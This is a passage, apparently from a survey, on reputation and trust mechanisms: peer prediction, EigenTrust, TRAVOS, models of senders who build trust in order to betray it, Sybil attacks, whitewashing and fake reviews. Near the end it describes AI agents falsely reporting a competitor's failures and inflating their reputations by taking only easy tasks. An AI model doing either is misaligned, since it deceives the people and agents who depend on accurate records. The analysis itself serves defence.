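A rater may also have a private reason to lie, such as friendship with the seller. The office can overcome this by raising the payments, but they can become large. In this example, a buyer who had a bad experience loses only 0.07 points on average by lying. To outweigh a bribe of 10 euros, each point would have to be worth about 145 euros. The payment for reporting a good experience would then vary by about 130 euros, depending on what the other rater reported.

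The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that raters and the office agree on the probabilities and that the product's quality is fixed. Miller and colleagues warn that rating sellers is harder, because if a seller deliberately varies the service, one buyer's experience may not predict another's. A deceptive sender can likewise lie to some receivers and not others, so peer prediction is better suited to judging products than to exposing such senders.

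### One public score or many private ones

EigenTrust gives each agent one public score, so a community of 1,000 agents needs only 1,000 scores, and a newcomer can look them up immediately. If every receiver instead keeps its own score for every sender, as in TRAVOS, the same community may need nearly a million scores, and each receiver has to learn which advisers to believe.

But a public score can mislead when a sender treats receivers differently. Suppose a sender answers yes-or-no questions truthfully 95% of the time for its partners and 25% of the time for its rivals. If each group supplies half the reports, the sender's public score for honesty is 0.60. A rival that starts at even odds and relies on this score will assign a probability of 0.60 to whatever the sender says, when it should assign 0.25. Kamvar and colleagues suggest that peers could combine the public score with their own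 opinion. A peer could then avoid another that served it badly but treated everyone else well.

Differences in taste cause a similar problem. Economists on a review panel may prefer economics proposals, while computer scientists prefer proposals in their own field, and an average score hides the difference. The office would have to learn how each type of rater tends to judge each type of product to allow for this in peer prediction, and that requires a long history of ratings.

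TRAVOS adjusts to such differences without identifying their cause. If sellers treat an adviser better than they treat the receiver, the adviser's reports will predict the receiver's experience poorly, and the receiver will give them less weight. The adviser may still be honest, and if so, a receiver that told others to distrust it would be spreading a false reputation.

A sender's reliability may also depend on the subject. Teacy and colleagues recommend judging an agent separately for different kinds of obligation, since its past conduct is most informative about similar tasks. But this leaves the receiver with fewer observations for each judgement, so it needs advice from other agents even more.

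Public scores can also give a lasting advantage to agents that were lucky early on. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 good peers who always downloaded from the highest-scoring peer that offered the file. One peer came to dominate the network, a different one in each run. They solved this by making a peer's chance of being chosen proportional to its score, and by reserving a 10% chance for peers with a score of zero.

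Gossip can make agents overconfident in both public and private scores, because repeated reports look like independent ones. If three advisers each report eight good dealings and two bad ones, but two of them are repeating the third, a receiver that adds their counts gets 24 good and six bad from ten observations. Checking the advisers' reports against outcomes will not reveal the copying, because an adviser who repeats accurate reports will also be accurate.

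One remedy is for advisers to report only what they have experienced themselves. In EigenTrust, for example, each peer bases its opinions on its own downloads, and other peers' opinions affect only how much weight its opinions receive. But a receiver that sees only a count usually cannot tell whether the adviser has followed the rule. Miller and colleagues suggest that when raters report in turn, the system should hide some reports until a whole group has finished. This stops raters from copying reports they see in the system, but they can still talk to each other outside it.

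### Comparing the methods when most advisers lie

TRAVOS and EigenTrust were tested by their own designers. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (Zhang, 2012) compares TRAVOS with three other systems in a simulated market with 20 buyers and 20 sellers. The extended Beta system discards ratings that disagree with the majority. iCLUB keeps advisers whose ratings resemble the buyer's, while Personalized weights advisers by how closely their ratings match the buyer's. Both turn to other advisers' opinions when the buyer has too little experience.

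Each buyer made one purchase a day for 100 days, and about half of all purchases went to two large rival sellers, one honest and one dishonest. A score of 1 means honest buyers always chose the honest seller over its rival, and −1 means they always chose the dishonest one. There were six liars when they were a minority and 14 when they were a majority. Some lied from the start, while others rated the smaller sellers honestly before they began lying. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

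| System | Minority lies from the start | Minority earns trust first | Majority lies from the start | Majority earns trust first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Beta system | 0.84 | 0.87 | −0.98 | −0.63 |
| iCLUB | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.09 | 0.95 |
| TRAVOS | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Personalized | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

The figure of 1.01 is possible because the number of purchases from the two large sellers varied by chance. All four systems coped with both lying minorities in the table, but the Beta system scored −0.48 against a minority that changed identities every day. The Beta system failed against a lying majority because it discarded the honest ratings. TRAVOS resisted a majority that lied from the start, but failed when the liars earned trust first, because it assumes advisers do not change. None of the four withstood a majority that changed identities every day.

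Discounting can fail when liars are the majority, even if a system correctly identifies them, if it reduces their weight too little. Zhang gives the example of 14 liars with a weight of 0.4 and six honest advisers with a weight of 0.6, each of whom rates an honest seller once. The seller's expected honesty is (0.6 × 6 + 1)/(0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 6 + 2) = 0.41. A dishonest seller would score 0.59.

Zhang's solution was to exclude every adviser whose trust score was below 0.5 and then filter the remaining ratings. Combining Personalized with the Beta system in this way gave a score of at least 0.87 against every attack, including those with changing identities. But TRAVOS combined with the Beta system still scored −0.57 against a majority of liars who had first earned trust, because most of them had trust scores slightly above 0.5.

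## Why a good reputation is valuable, and when it pays to spend it

Some of the liars in Zhang's simulated market rated the smaller sellers honestly at first to build good records. Receivers give more weight to senders with good records, so the liars' later false ratings had more influence.

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows how reputation turns into influence. In one of his examples, an investor asks an adviser about a risky asset. A good adviser wants the investor to choose well and is right with probability γ. A bad adviser has surplus stock to sell and always recommends buying. The investor starts at even odds that the asset is worth buying, and believes with probability λ that the adviser is good. A recommendation to buy then raises the probability that the asset is worth buying from 0.5 to

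(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ).

If good advisers are right three times in four, an adviser the investor fully trusts (λ = 1) can raise the probability to 0.75. With λ = 0.8 she can raise it to 0.67, with λ = 0.5 to 0.58, and with λ = 0 she cannot change it.

Influence brings other rewards. Ottaviani and Sørensen note in *Reputational cheap talk* (2006) that consultants with better reputations can charge more and that politicians who seem well informed are more likely to win re-election. But an adviser may care about her reputation even if she wants none of these rewards, as Morris's good adviser does because she wants the investor to listen when she has something useful to say.

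All these rewards depend on what receivers believe about a sender, so an honest sender whom nobody trusts gets none of them. With λ = 0.8, the investor acts on a probability of 0.67 whoever gave the advice. The correct probability is 0.75 if the adviser is good, so the investor buys too little, and 0.50 if she is bad, so the investor buys too much. The investor's figure is still right on average, because a third of all recommendations to buy come from bad advisers. A bad adviser profits from the gap between 0.67 and 0.50, which exists only because the investor cannot tell her from a good one.

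### When a lie pays

Suppose a sender earns v in each round in which receivers believe it, and values a reward in the next round at d times the same reward now. The factor d can reflect impatience or the chance that the relationship will end. If the sender stays honest, its future rounds are worth dv + d²v + …, which adds up to dv/(1 − d). A lie gains g immediately, but with probability q receivers catch it and never believe the sender again. The lie pays if

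g > qdv / (1 − d).

The table gives the smallest gain that would tempt a sender who earns v = 1 per round.

| Value of the next round (d) | Receivers catch every lie | Receivers catch one lie in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9.9 |

The threshold is the same for a sender who plans to lie in every round. With d = 0.9 and q = 0.1, a sender who gains 2 from each lie can expect a total of 15.8, compared with 10 for an honest sender, even though receivers catch it after ten lies on average.

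A sender that expects a bigger opportunity to lie later has more to lose by lying now. Suppose d is 0.9, receivers catch every lie, and one round in 20 offers a gain of 20 from lying. The prospect of that lie raises the value of the sender's future from 9 to 12.4. The sender would therefore refuse to tell a lie worth 10, although it would tell that lie under the basic condition. Until the big opportunity comes, its record looks exactly like an honest sender's.

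The condition also assumes that nobody knows when the relationship will end. If both sides know which round is the last, the sender has nothing to lose by lying in it. A receiver that expects this will ignore the last message, so the sender has no reason to protect its reputation in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that slight uncertainty about a player's motives can prevent this. If the receiver thinks the sender might be honest by nature, a dishonest sender can gain by acting honestly.

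### Building trust in order to betray it

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studies a receiver who does not know whether a sender is a friend or an enemy. The sender becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, and Sobel describes when the sender gains by exploiting that credibility. As Morris explains, the enemy in this model wants the opposite of what the receiver wants. The enemy tells the truth only so that the receiver will believe a later lie.

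A two-round game, simpler than Sobel's, shows how the stakes determine when an enemy lies. Suppose the receiver initially thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the sender is a friend. In each round, the sender knows the answer to a yes-or-no question, and the receiver, starting from even odds, assigns a probability to each answer. The receiver's loss is the square of the probability it gave to the wrong answer, multiplied by the stakes. A friend tells the truth, while an enemy tries to maximize the total loss. The receiver learns the right answer after each round, so a lie exposes the enemy.

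In the second round, an enemy no longer has a reason to protect its reputation, so it lies. If the receiver still trusts it at 0.8, the receiver loses 0.8² = 0.64 times the stakes. If the enemy has already exposed itself, the receiver ignores it, keeps its belief at 0.5 and loses 0.5² = 0.25 times the stakes. Keeping its reputation at 0.8 is therefore worth 0.39 times the second round's stakes to the enemy.

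| First-round stakes compared with second-round stakes | What an enemy does in the first round | Sender's reputation after a true first message |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.39 times | Always tells the truth | 0.80 |
| Equal | Lies 83% of the time | 0.96 |
| More than 1.25 times | Always lies | 1.00 |

When the first-round stakes are low, the receiver can safely believe the first message, even if it comes from an enemy. But a true first message doesn't improve the sender's reputation, because an enemy would have told the truth too, as Pujol did about the convoy. An enemy saves its lie for the round with the highest stakes, so an adviser who is honest at first can still be dangerous, however many bits of information its reports reveal.

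Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) observe that in models of this kind, senders typically build trust early and then destroy it by exploiting it. In their own model, a reputation for ignorance is valuable. A spy who may have secret intelligence about a target avoids using it so that the target will think the spy knows nothing and will act more openly.

### Hiding lies among honest mistakes

A single lie exposes the enemy in the two-round game because a friend never makes mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to senders whose private information is sometimes wrong. Its main example is a company insider who makes announcements about an asset. Gelsomini explains that the insider can make a false announcement and then trade on the incorrect price. When the announcement turns out to be false, investors cannot be sure it was a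 lie. Benabou and Laroque conclude that an insider can manipulate prices repeatedly without investors ever fully finding out.

Suppose honest insiders are right 80% of the time, and an opportunist with equally good information states the opposite of what she believes one time in four. Her announcements are then right 65% of the time. Suppose also that investors know these rates and initially think she is honest with probability 0.90. A false announcement lowers that probability only to 0.84, and a true one raises it to 0.92. On average, it takes about 36 announcements, nine of them lies, to lower it to 0.50.

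If she lies only one time in 20, it takes about 800 announcements, and she can tell about 40 lies. Rare lies are harder to detect, so she can tell more of them in total. This also makes the q in the basic condition harder to determine, because each lie reduces her reputation a little instead of risking all of it at once. Benabou and Laroque suggest that where people cannot easily verify truthfulness, restrictions on trading by insiders may be necessary.

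Receivers do eventually learn what kind of sender they face. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved that when others observe a player's conduct only through noisy public signals, the player cannot permanently keep a false reputation for behaviour that would not be an equilibrium if everyone knew its true type. Once receivers are almost certain that a sender is honest, one more false message hardly changes their minds, so the sender has little reason not to lie, but the lies gradually show up in its record. This result is about the long run, however, and the insider who lies one time in 20 could make a great deal of money before her 800th announcement.

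Morris found a similar pattern in his model. A bad adviser who cares much more about a later decision than about the present one is most likely to tell the truth when her reputation is middling. If her reputation is very low or very high, one message will not change it much, so she lies most of the time.

### Honest advisers who protect their reputations

In the cases so far, reputation gives dishonest senders some reason to tell the truth. Morris shows that it can also give honest senders a reason to lie. In one of his examples, a Cold War foreign policy analyst favours better relations with Cuba but is not soft on communism. If she recommends better relations, the policy maker may conclude that she is a sympathiser and discount her advice on other matters.

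Suppose the policy maker initially thinks better relations are as likely to be wise as unwise, and thinks the analyst is unbiased with probability 0.8. An unbiased analyst is right three times in four and reports what she believes. A biased analyst recommends better relations whatever she believes. Morris shows that this is her best strategy if she cares equally about this decision and one later decision. The policy maker eventually learns which policy was right.

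| Analyst's advice | Reputation if she was right | Reputation if she was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Improve relations | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Do not improve relations | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The analyst damages her reputation if she recommends better relations and proves that she is unbiased if she advises against them, whether or not her advice turns out to be right.

An unbiased analyst who cares only about good policy therefore has to weigh this decision against later ones. With Morris's squared-error payoffs, she would start to lie only if the later decision mattered about 34 times as much as this one, or about 12 times as much if the policy maker's initial trust in her were 0.5. These multiples are large, but an analyst may well face them on a minor question at the start of a long career.

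If later decisions matter enough, the first piece of advice carries no information. The more an unbiased analyst wants to look unbiased, the more often she advises against better relations regardless of what she knows, and the less this advice reveals. A biased analyst then has less reason to recommend better relations, because doing so damages her reputation more and the policy maker won't believe her anyway. In the end, neither analyst's advice depends on what she knows.

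A policy maker who keeps track of an analyst's reputation may still benefit. Biased analysts sometimes give more honest advice to protect their reputations, and their advice helps the policy maker identify them. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice. If the present decision matters more to the policy maker than the later one, honest analysts can tell the truth despite the risk to their reputations, and tracking reputation helps.

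The result depends on everyone knowing which way a biased adviser leans. In the models of Sobel and of Benabou and Laroque, the enemy wants the receiver to be wrong but doesn't care in which direction, so telling the truth never makes an honest sender look like an enemy. Honest advisers also have less difficulty if they can prove what they saw or value telling the truth for its own sake. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, show that in some circumstances unbiased experts even take politically incorrect positions deliberately to improve their reputations.

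### Experts who want to seem able

Ottaviani and Sørensen study experts who have no stake in the receiver's decision and want only to seem well informed. Even though an evaluator compares each expert's report with what later happens, the experts' best strategy is usually to withhold part of what they know.

The simplest version of the model has two possible outcomes, and experts do not know how able they are. Suppose their private information is right three times in four on average. They can report it truthfully in equilibrium only if the evaluator's initial probability for each outcome is between 0.25 and 0.75.

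For example, suppose investors think a takeover has an 80% chance of going through, and an analyst's private information suggests that it will fail. Taking both into account, she should give it a 57% chance of success. Success is still more likely than failure, so she predicts it to have the best chance of being right. An analyst whose information favoured the takeover would make the same prediction, so investors learn nothing from it. If they had known her information, they would have lowered their estimate to 57%, or raised it to 92% if the information had been favourable.

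When experts' private information can take any value on a continuous scale, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full honesty is impossible except in special cases. In their main examples, experts want to shade their reports towards what the evaluator already expects, because an extreme forecast makes them look poorly informed. The evaluator allows for this, and the experts communicate only in broad categories.

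Experts who know their own ability may exaggerate instead. More able experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs, so if the evaluator takes stated beliefs at face value, experts look able when they state extreme ones. If the evaluator expects experts to report their raw information, they still shift their reports towards the expected answer, though more able experts do so less.

An expert's advice can also affect whether anyone later finds out if she was right. In a model by the economist Fanny Camara, the more favourable the audience's beliefs are after hearing the expert, the better its information about the outcome. An investor who turns down a project, for instance, may never learn whether it would have succeeded. In this model, a better initial reputation can make an expert less credible. A receiver that judges senders by outcomes should therefore check whether the sender's advice determined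 which outcomes the receiver saw.

### What buyers pay for a seller's reputation

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, measured how much a good reputation is worth to a seller. An established eBay dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards under his usual identity and under new identities with little history. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more for lots sold under the established identity. Since the seller and the kind of goods were the same, the difference reflects what buyers believed about him.

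In the basic condition, this premium is v, the extra amount a seller earns per sale by keeping his identity instead of starting again. A seller who takes the money and keeps the item gains about the full price, or 12 times the premium. Even if that fraud were certain to ruin his reputation, it would be profitable unless he expected to make the equivalent of more than 12 further sales, after discounting. The premium alone is therefore a weak deterrent for a seller about to leave the market, although he may also fear expulsion or prosecution.

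In a smaller companion experiment, one or two negative ratings did not measurably affect what buyers would pay a new seller. When receivers overlook negative ratings, sources lose less by earning them. Both results come from cheap collectibles, and buyers may care more about a seller's record when they have more to lose.

### Advisers competing for a client

A sender whom nobody believes gains nothing from its reputation, so v is 0 in the basic condition and any lie that might benefit the sender is worth telling. Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) studied this situation in *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, using two advisers who compete for the same client.

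In each round, the client hires one adviser to bet on whether a lottery will come out black or white. Both advisers see the same evidence, and both publicly state a probability for black. After the draw, the client revises the weight given to each adviser:

new w₁ = w₁c₁² / (w₁c₁² + w₂c₂²),

where c is the probability that an adviser gave to the colour that won. The client hires the adviser with the higher weight in the next round.

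Suppose the first adviser has a weight of 0.8 and gives black a probability of 5/9. If the second adviser agrees, the weights stay the same and the client continues to ignore it. If the second adviser instead declares white certain and white wins, its weight rises from 0.20 to 0.56 and the client hires it. If black wins, its weight falls to zero, but the client was already ignoring it. The adviser with the client's attention does best by making cautious forecasts close to the evidence.

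Kurvers and colleagues tested a milder version of this strategy in a pilot study and six experiments with 802 participants in all. The participants were the clients, and the researchers programmed the advisers. One adviser always reported the evidence honestly. The other did the same unless the client was ignoring it and the evidence was weak, in which case it recommended the opposite colour with medium confidence.

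Although the strategic adviser was never more accurate than the honest one, it generally gained clients over the 20 rounds. In an experiment with 160 people, its advantage grew fastest when the evidence was weakest. Groups of five who voted on which adviser to hire and pairs who discussed the choice also came to favour it. An experiment with 45 people showed the same trend, but it was too small to rule out chance. In two experiments, the researchers departed from their registered plan by keeping participants who had tried only one adviser. More of these people had stayed with the strategic adviser than with the honest one.

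When the evidence was weak, clients were most likely to switch advisers after losing a bet on which the adviser they ignored had recommended the other colour, because they took that adviser's lucky disagreement as a sign of skill. By contrast, Ottaviani and Sørensen found that competition need not change experts' reports if the experts have independent information and a rational evaluator judges them. The contrarian's success therefore depends on clients who read too much into single outcomes.

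Clients who switched advisers lost no money in these experiments, because the strategic adviser became honest once hired. But the honest adviser lost influence for no good reason, and real advisers who win attention this way might not become honest afterwards.

### Distrust of both steady and changing advice

An honest adviser may have to change her advice as evidence accumulates, which a biased adviser never does. In *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (2026), Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa tested how receivers respond to changing and unchanging advice in an experiment with 262 people at Waseda University in Tokyo. A hidden pot was either blue or red, and three of its five balls matched its colour. In each of 10 or 20 rounds, an adviser saw three random draws and recommended a colour, then a receiver guessed the pot's colour. The pot stayed the same in every round, and nobody learned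 its colour until the end.

An unbiased adviser earned money when the guess was right, and a biased one earned money whenever the guesser chose a particular colour. Depending on the condition, the adviser was unbiased with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 1. In equilibrium, a guesser with no other information should always follow the advice, because it is at least slightly informative and biases towards red and blue are equally likely.

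When the adviser was human and might be biased, guessers followed the advice only about 75% of the time. They were less likely to follow it if she had just changed the colour she recommended, or the longer she had repeated the same one. When they knew the adviser was unbiased, changes still made them less likely to follow the advice, but repetition did not. This suggests that they took repetition as a sign of bias and a change as a sign of poor knowledge.

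After the game, guessers were more likely to think their adviser was unbiased if she had changed the colour she recommended more often. So an adviser who changed her advice could improve her reputation for honesty while making the guesser less willing to rely on her.

Guessers' distrust of changed advice may have been more reasonable than it looks. Nearly 90% of the unbiased human advisers' recommendations matched the majority of the latest three draws, as if the advisers had forgotten the earlier ones. A recommendation made this way is right 65% of the time. If such an adviser says red, red and then blue, the three recommendations together still favour red, so the guesser should ignore the last one. Kamijo and colleagues show that the advisers' short memories cannot justify the distrust of repeated advice, since a run of identical recommendations is still evidence for the recommended colour.

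In some conditions, both the guesser and the adviser drew from the pot, and the guesser saw one ball per round. Guessers were right no less often than without the extra draws, although in theory the draws could have made communication break down. They also became better at rejecting wrong advice. Even weak independent evidence can help a receiver check a sender whose motives are uncertain.

Guessers followed the advice more often when it came from a computer program whose rules they knew. Kamijo and colleagues conclude that removing the suspicion of hidden motives largely restores trust. But in their regression, guessers were still clearly less likely to follow advice from programs that might be biased when that advice had changed. The conditions with computer advisers had only 18 to 20 participants each, and the researchers did not register the study in advance.

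## How reputations are faked, and what defences achieve

A good reputation benefits an agent whether or not the agent deserves it, so some agents fake one. A receiver that consults a sender's record usually assumes that each identity belongs to a different agent, that agents keep the same identity, that raters are sincere, and that the tasks on the record resemble the next one. Each common form of manipulation violates one of these assumptions.

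| Manipulation | False assumption | Typical sign | Main defence | Cost of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil attack | Each identity is a different agent | Many identities that mostly vouch for one another | An authority that issues one identity per agent | Everyone has to trust the authority |
| Whitewashing | Agents keep the same identity | Identities that vanish after a bad report while new ones appear | Distrust of newcomers, entry fees or permanent pseudonyms | Honest newcomers pay too, or nobody can start afresh |
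| Ballot-stuffing (unfairly high ratings) | Raters are sincere | Praise that later customers contradict | Ratings from real customers only, weighted by each rater's record | Fewer ratings, and some honest ones lost |
| Bad-mouthing (unfairly low ratings) | Raters are sincere | Complaints that other customers do not share | The same | The same |
| Collecting easy successes | Past tasks resemble the next | A long record of small or simple tasks | Separate records for each kind of task | Less evidence in each record |

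These signs are not proof, because honest friends also vouch mostly for one another, and an honest seller may leave a site after one unfair complaint.

### One agent with many identities

Pujol carried out a Sybil attack on German intelligence by inventing 27 sub-agents. On a computer network, one agent can pose as many without inventing biographies. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examines whether a computer can tell that two strangers are different agents if no central authority vouches for them. The computer receives only their messages, so it has to set them a task that one agent could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles before a deadline. Douceur proved four results about such tests.

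The first is that the puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 50 times that participant's computing power can pass as 50 agents. The second is that the receiver has to test every identity at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use the same computer for one test after another and create as many identities as it likes.

If a receiver saves effort by accepting any newcomer for whom ten accepted identities vouch, an attacker that gets ten identities through the test can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. Honest participants also have to coordinate when they test newcomers. If 1,000 of them test at different times, an attacker with the weakest computer on the network can approach 100 separate groups of ten, using a different name each time, and end up with 100 identities, each vouched for by ten honest participants.

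Telling strangers apart without an authority therefore requires participants to have nearly equal resources, everyone to test identities simultaneously, and each newcomer to have more vouchers than there are attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. His model otherwise favours the defender, since every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption, which makes the negative result stronger. Creating extra identities can still take effort, however, so puzzles can protect a system in which that effort exceeds what an identity's owner could gain by misusing it.

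Some systems rely implicitly on an authority. Douceur's example is CFS, a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses and so depended on the organisation that allocates those addresses. He warned that a proposed change to internet addressing, though unrelated to CFS, would weaken this protection.

An explicit authority must ensure that no agent gets more than one certificate. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification is the most common solution in the research literature, but Douceur gives no method for ensuring this. Ford and Strauss propose doing it in person, at "pseudonym parties" where each person who attends receives one online persona. This relies on the fact that a person cannot easily be in two places at once, but it requires everyone to attend.

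### Scores that extra identities cannot raise

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that if agents can create identities freely, no symmetric scoring rule can make the extra identities worthless, apart from trivial rules such as giving everyone the same score. A rule is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of opinions, so that renaming the agents would not change their scores.

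One attack is to copy the whole network. The attacker invents a counterpart for every member, including itself, and gives the counterparts the same opinions of one another that the real members hold. The network now has two identical halves, so a reputation rule that ignores names has to give each counterpart the same score as the original. The attacker therefore controls an identity that scores as highly as the most trusted real member.

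To escape this result, a rule must treat some agents differently from the start. Traupman mentions one such scheme, by Feldman and colleagues, which calculates reputation as a maximum flow. Each opinion is like a pipe whose width represents the amount of trust, and a sender's reputation with a receiver is the most that could flow from the receiver to the sender. Suppose an attacker creates 1,000 identities that trust one another completely, and honest agents give the group 3 units of trust in all. No more than 3 units can flow into the group, so none of its members can score above 3.

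Even so, each of the 1,000 identities could have a score of 3, and a receiver that counted their recommendations separately would give the group a weight of 3,000. To avoid this, the receiver would have to calculate the flow to the whole group, which requires knowing, or at least suspecting, that the identities belong together.

Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which flow-based rules of this kind are Sybil-proof, but asymmetry alone does not make a rule Sybil-proof. EigenTrust is asymmetric because it favours named pre-trusted peers. Yet in the earlier case where peer B sends A one good file, if B adds a second identity and the two praise each other, their combined share of trust rises from 44% to 80%. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stronger requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for networks whose members do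 work for one another. Flow-based scores also differ from one receiver to the next, so they lack the convenience of a public score.

### Leaving a bad record behind

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, recount a newspaper report about a woman who joined an online support group for people with eating disorders. To gain sympathy, she claimed to have an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another. When last heard of, she was telling people she was dying of AIDS.

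Some scoring rules reward dishonest sellers for opening new accounts. The Beta reputation system gives a newcomer an expected honesty of 0.5. A seller with one honest sale and three frauds has 0.33, so it can improve its score by starting again under a new name. A lower starting score would remove this incentive, but it would also rate honest newcomers as probable cheats.

Friedman and Resnick show that a community with free identities cannot avoid a loss of this kind. In their model, players from a large population are paired at random, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see each identity's record. At the end of each round, newcomers replace some of the players, and any player can take a new identity for free.

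When identities are permanent, the threat of one round of punishment is enough to keep everyone cooperating, but a cheat who can easily take a new identity can avoid the punishment by returning as a newcomer. In the model, veterans can prevent this by sometimes defecting against newcomers who cooperate.

Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round. A veteran who cheats a cooperative partner gains 1 point immediately and has a 0.9 chance of playing the next round. To cancel that gain, a round as a newcomer must be worth 1/0.9 = 1.11 points less than a round as a veteran. Veterans can create that difference by defecting against newcomers 58% of the time. A newcomer then expects to lose 0.05 points in its first round, while a veteran expects to gain 1.06.

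If a share α of the players leave each round, the average payoff per round is

1 − α/(2 − α),

compared with 1 when everyone cooperates. With α = 0.1 it is 0.95. The average loss is small because each player pays dues only once, at the start.

If everyone threatened to defect forever after any act of cheating, nobody would cheat and newcomers could be welcomed, but one vandal or one player who pressed the wrong key would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where mistakes sometimes happen and fewer than 30% of players leave each round, no equilibrium does noticeably better than making newcomers accept worse treatment at first.

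Real communities put newcomers at a disadvantage in various ways. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, but send them to an established buyer immediately. When strangers traded cards for the game *Magic* online, the trader without a reputation had to post his card first. Suspicion can also change the character of a group. After a girl who said she was 15 had deceived an online group for parents of premature babies for months, members agreed to provide information so that a coordinator could check that they were such parents. Some newcomers found the atmosphere off-putting.

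### Entry fees and permanent pseudonyms

An entry fee replaces dues with money. If the community shares the fees among its members, a player who keeps one identity on average gets back what it paid, and only players who keep changing identities lose. But members may then stay just to collect their share, and players who expect to leave soon will not recover the fee.

A community that keeps its entry fees has to set a fee that suits both rich and poor players. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a unit of money is worth 1 point to a poor player and 0.01 to a rich one. If a tenth of the players leave each round, a player stays for ten rounds on average and can expect to earn 10 points, so a poor player will pay at most 10 units to join. A rich player who cheats gains 1 point and has a 0.9 chance of needing a new identity. The fee deters this only if it is at least 1/(0.9 × 0.01), or about 111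 units, which is more than a poor player will pay.

Friedman and Resnick prefer once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary gives each person at most one pseudonym in a given community and certifies that it is permanent. Members can still use ordinary pseudonyms, but others will distrust anyone who does, so honest members choose the permanent kind. In the model, this restores full cooperation, apart from mistakes, without dues or fees.

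A blind signature lets the intermediary certify a pseudonym without knowing whose it is. Friedman and Resnick explain the method with envelopes and carbon paper. A member writes a pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before, then signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet. She takes the sheet out and shows it to the community. The intermediary could still guess her pseudonym if she used it straight away, so she should wait for a random length of time first.

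This protects privacy, but the intermediary has to recognise real people, which brings back the problem of certification. It also has to decide how large a community each pseudonym covers. If all online support groups count as one community, a woman like the one in the newspaper report can disrupt only one of them. But a member wrongly expelled from one group may lose access to the others too.

### Insincere ratings

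Agents with genuine, lasting identities can still lie about one another. Zhang mentions three men who gave one another positive ratings several times and later sold a fake painting for a very high price.

How many false ratings an attacker needs depends on the existing record. Under the Beta reputation system, a seller with six good reports and four bad ones has an expected honesty of 0.58 and would need 38 false positive reports to reach 0.90. A rival with 19 good reports and one bad one has an expected honesty of 0.91, which 12 false complaints would reduce to 0.59. A seller may therefore need fewer false reports to overtake a good rival by damaging the rival's reputation than by inflating its own.

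Tomašev and colleagues describe how, among AI agents that hire one another, a client can damage a competitor's reputation by giving it valid tasks and then falsely reporting that it failed. The usual defence against false ratings is to accept ratings only from real customers, which does not stop this client because it is a real customer.

Fake praise can come from real customers too. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio followed Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. While the sellers were buying reviews, their products' average ratings and review counts rose briefly, and the manipulation substantially increased sales. After they stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for new products. This suggests that most sellers used fake reviews to promote poor products rather than to get good ones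 noticed.

Ratings can also become useless without any organised fraud. Friedman and Resnick report that one eBay buyer, after a transaction accidentally went wrong, received a cheque for more than he had paid and a request not to leave a negative comment. The site's founder, Pierre Omidyar, urged members to leave negative feedback when a seller deserved it, apparently because they were holding back for fear of getting it in return.

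Filippas, Horton and Golden describe a kinder motive in *Reputation Inflation*. Raters do not want to harm the person they are rating, so they feel pressure to give an above-average score. This raises the average, so the next rater must score even higher to avoid doing harm. Ratings become less effective over time because they give people a reason to behave well only if they could hurt them.

This can destroy most of the information in a rating. Suppose half of all jobs go well, and customers give five stars to 95% of the good jobs and 30% of the bad ones. Each rating then gives an average of 0.37 bits of information about whether the job went well. If customers instead give five stars to 99% of good jobs and 90% of bad ones, the average falls to 0.03 bits. A rating below five stars is still strong evidence of a bad job, but only one bad job in ten now receives one.

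A site can reduce the fear of retaliation by hiding both sides' ratings until each has submitted one. This doesn't stop raters from being too generous out of kindness. Private ratings might, but they help the next customer only if the site can use them without revealing who gave them.

### Success at the wrong tasks

An agent's record can be accurate and still mislead. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The danger is greatest when providing a small service lets an agent do great damage. *SybilGuard* (Yu, 2008) gives the example of computers that store backups for one another. A malicious computer can behave well at first and then delete someone else's data, which may be worth far more than the storage it provided.

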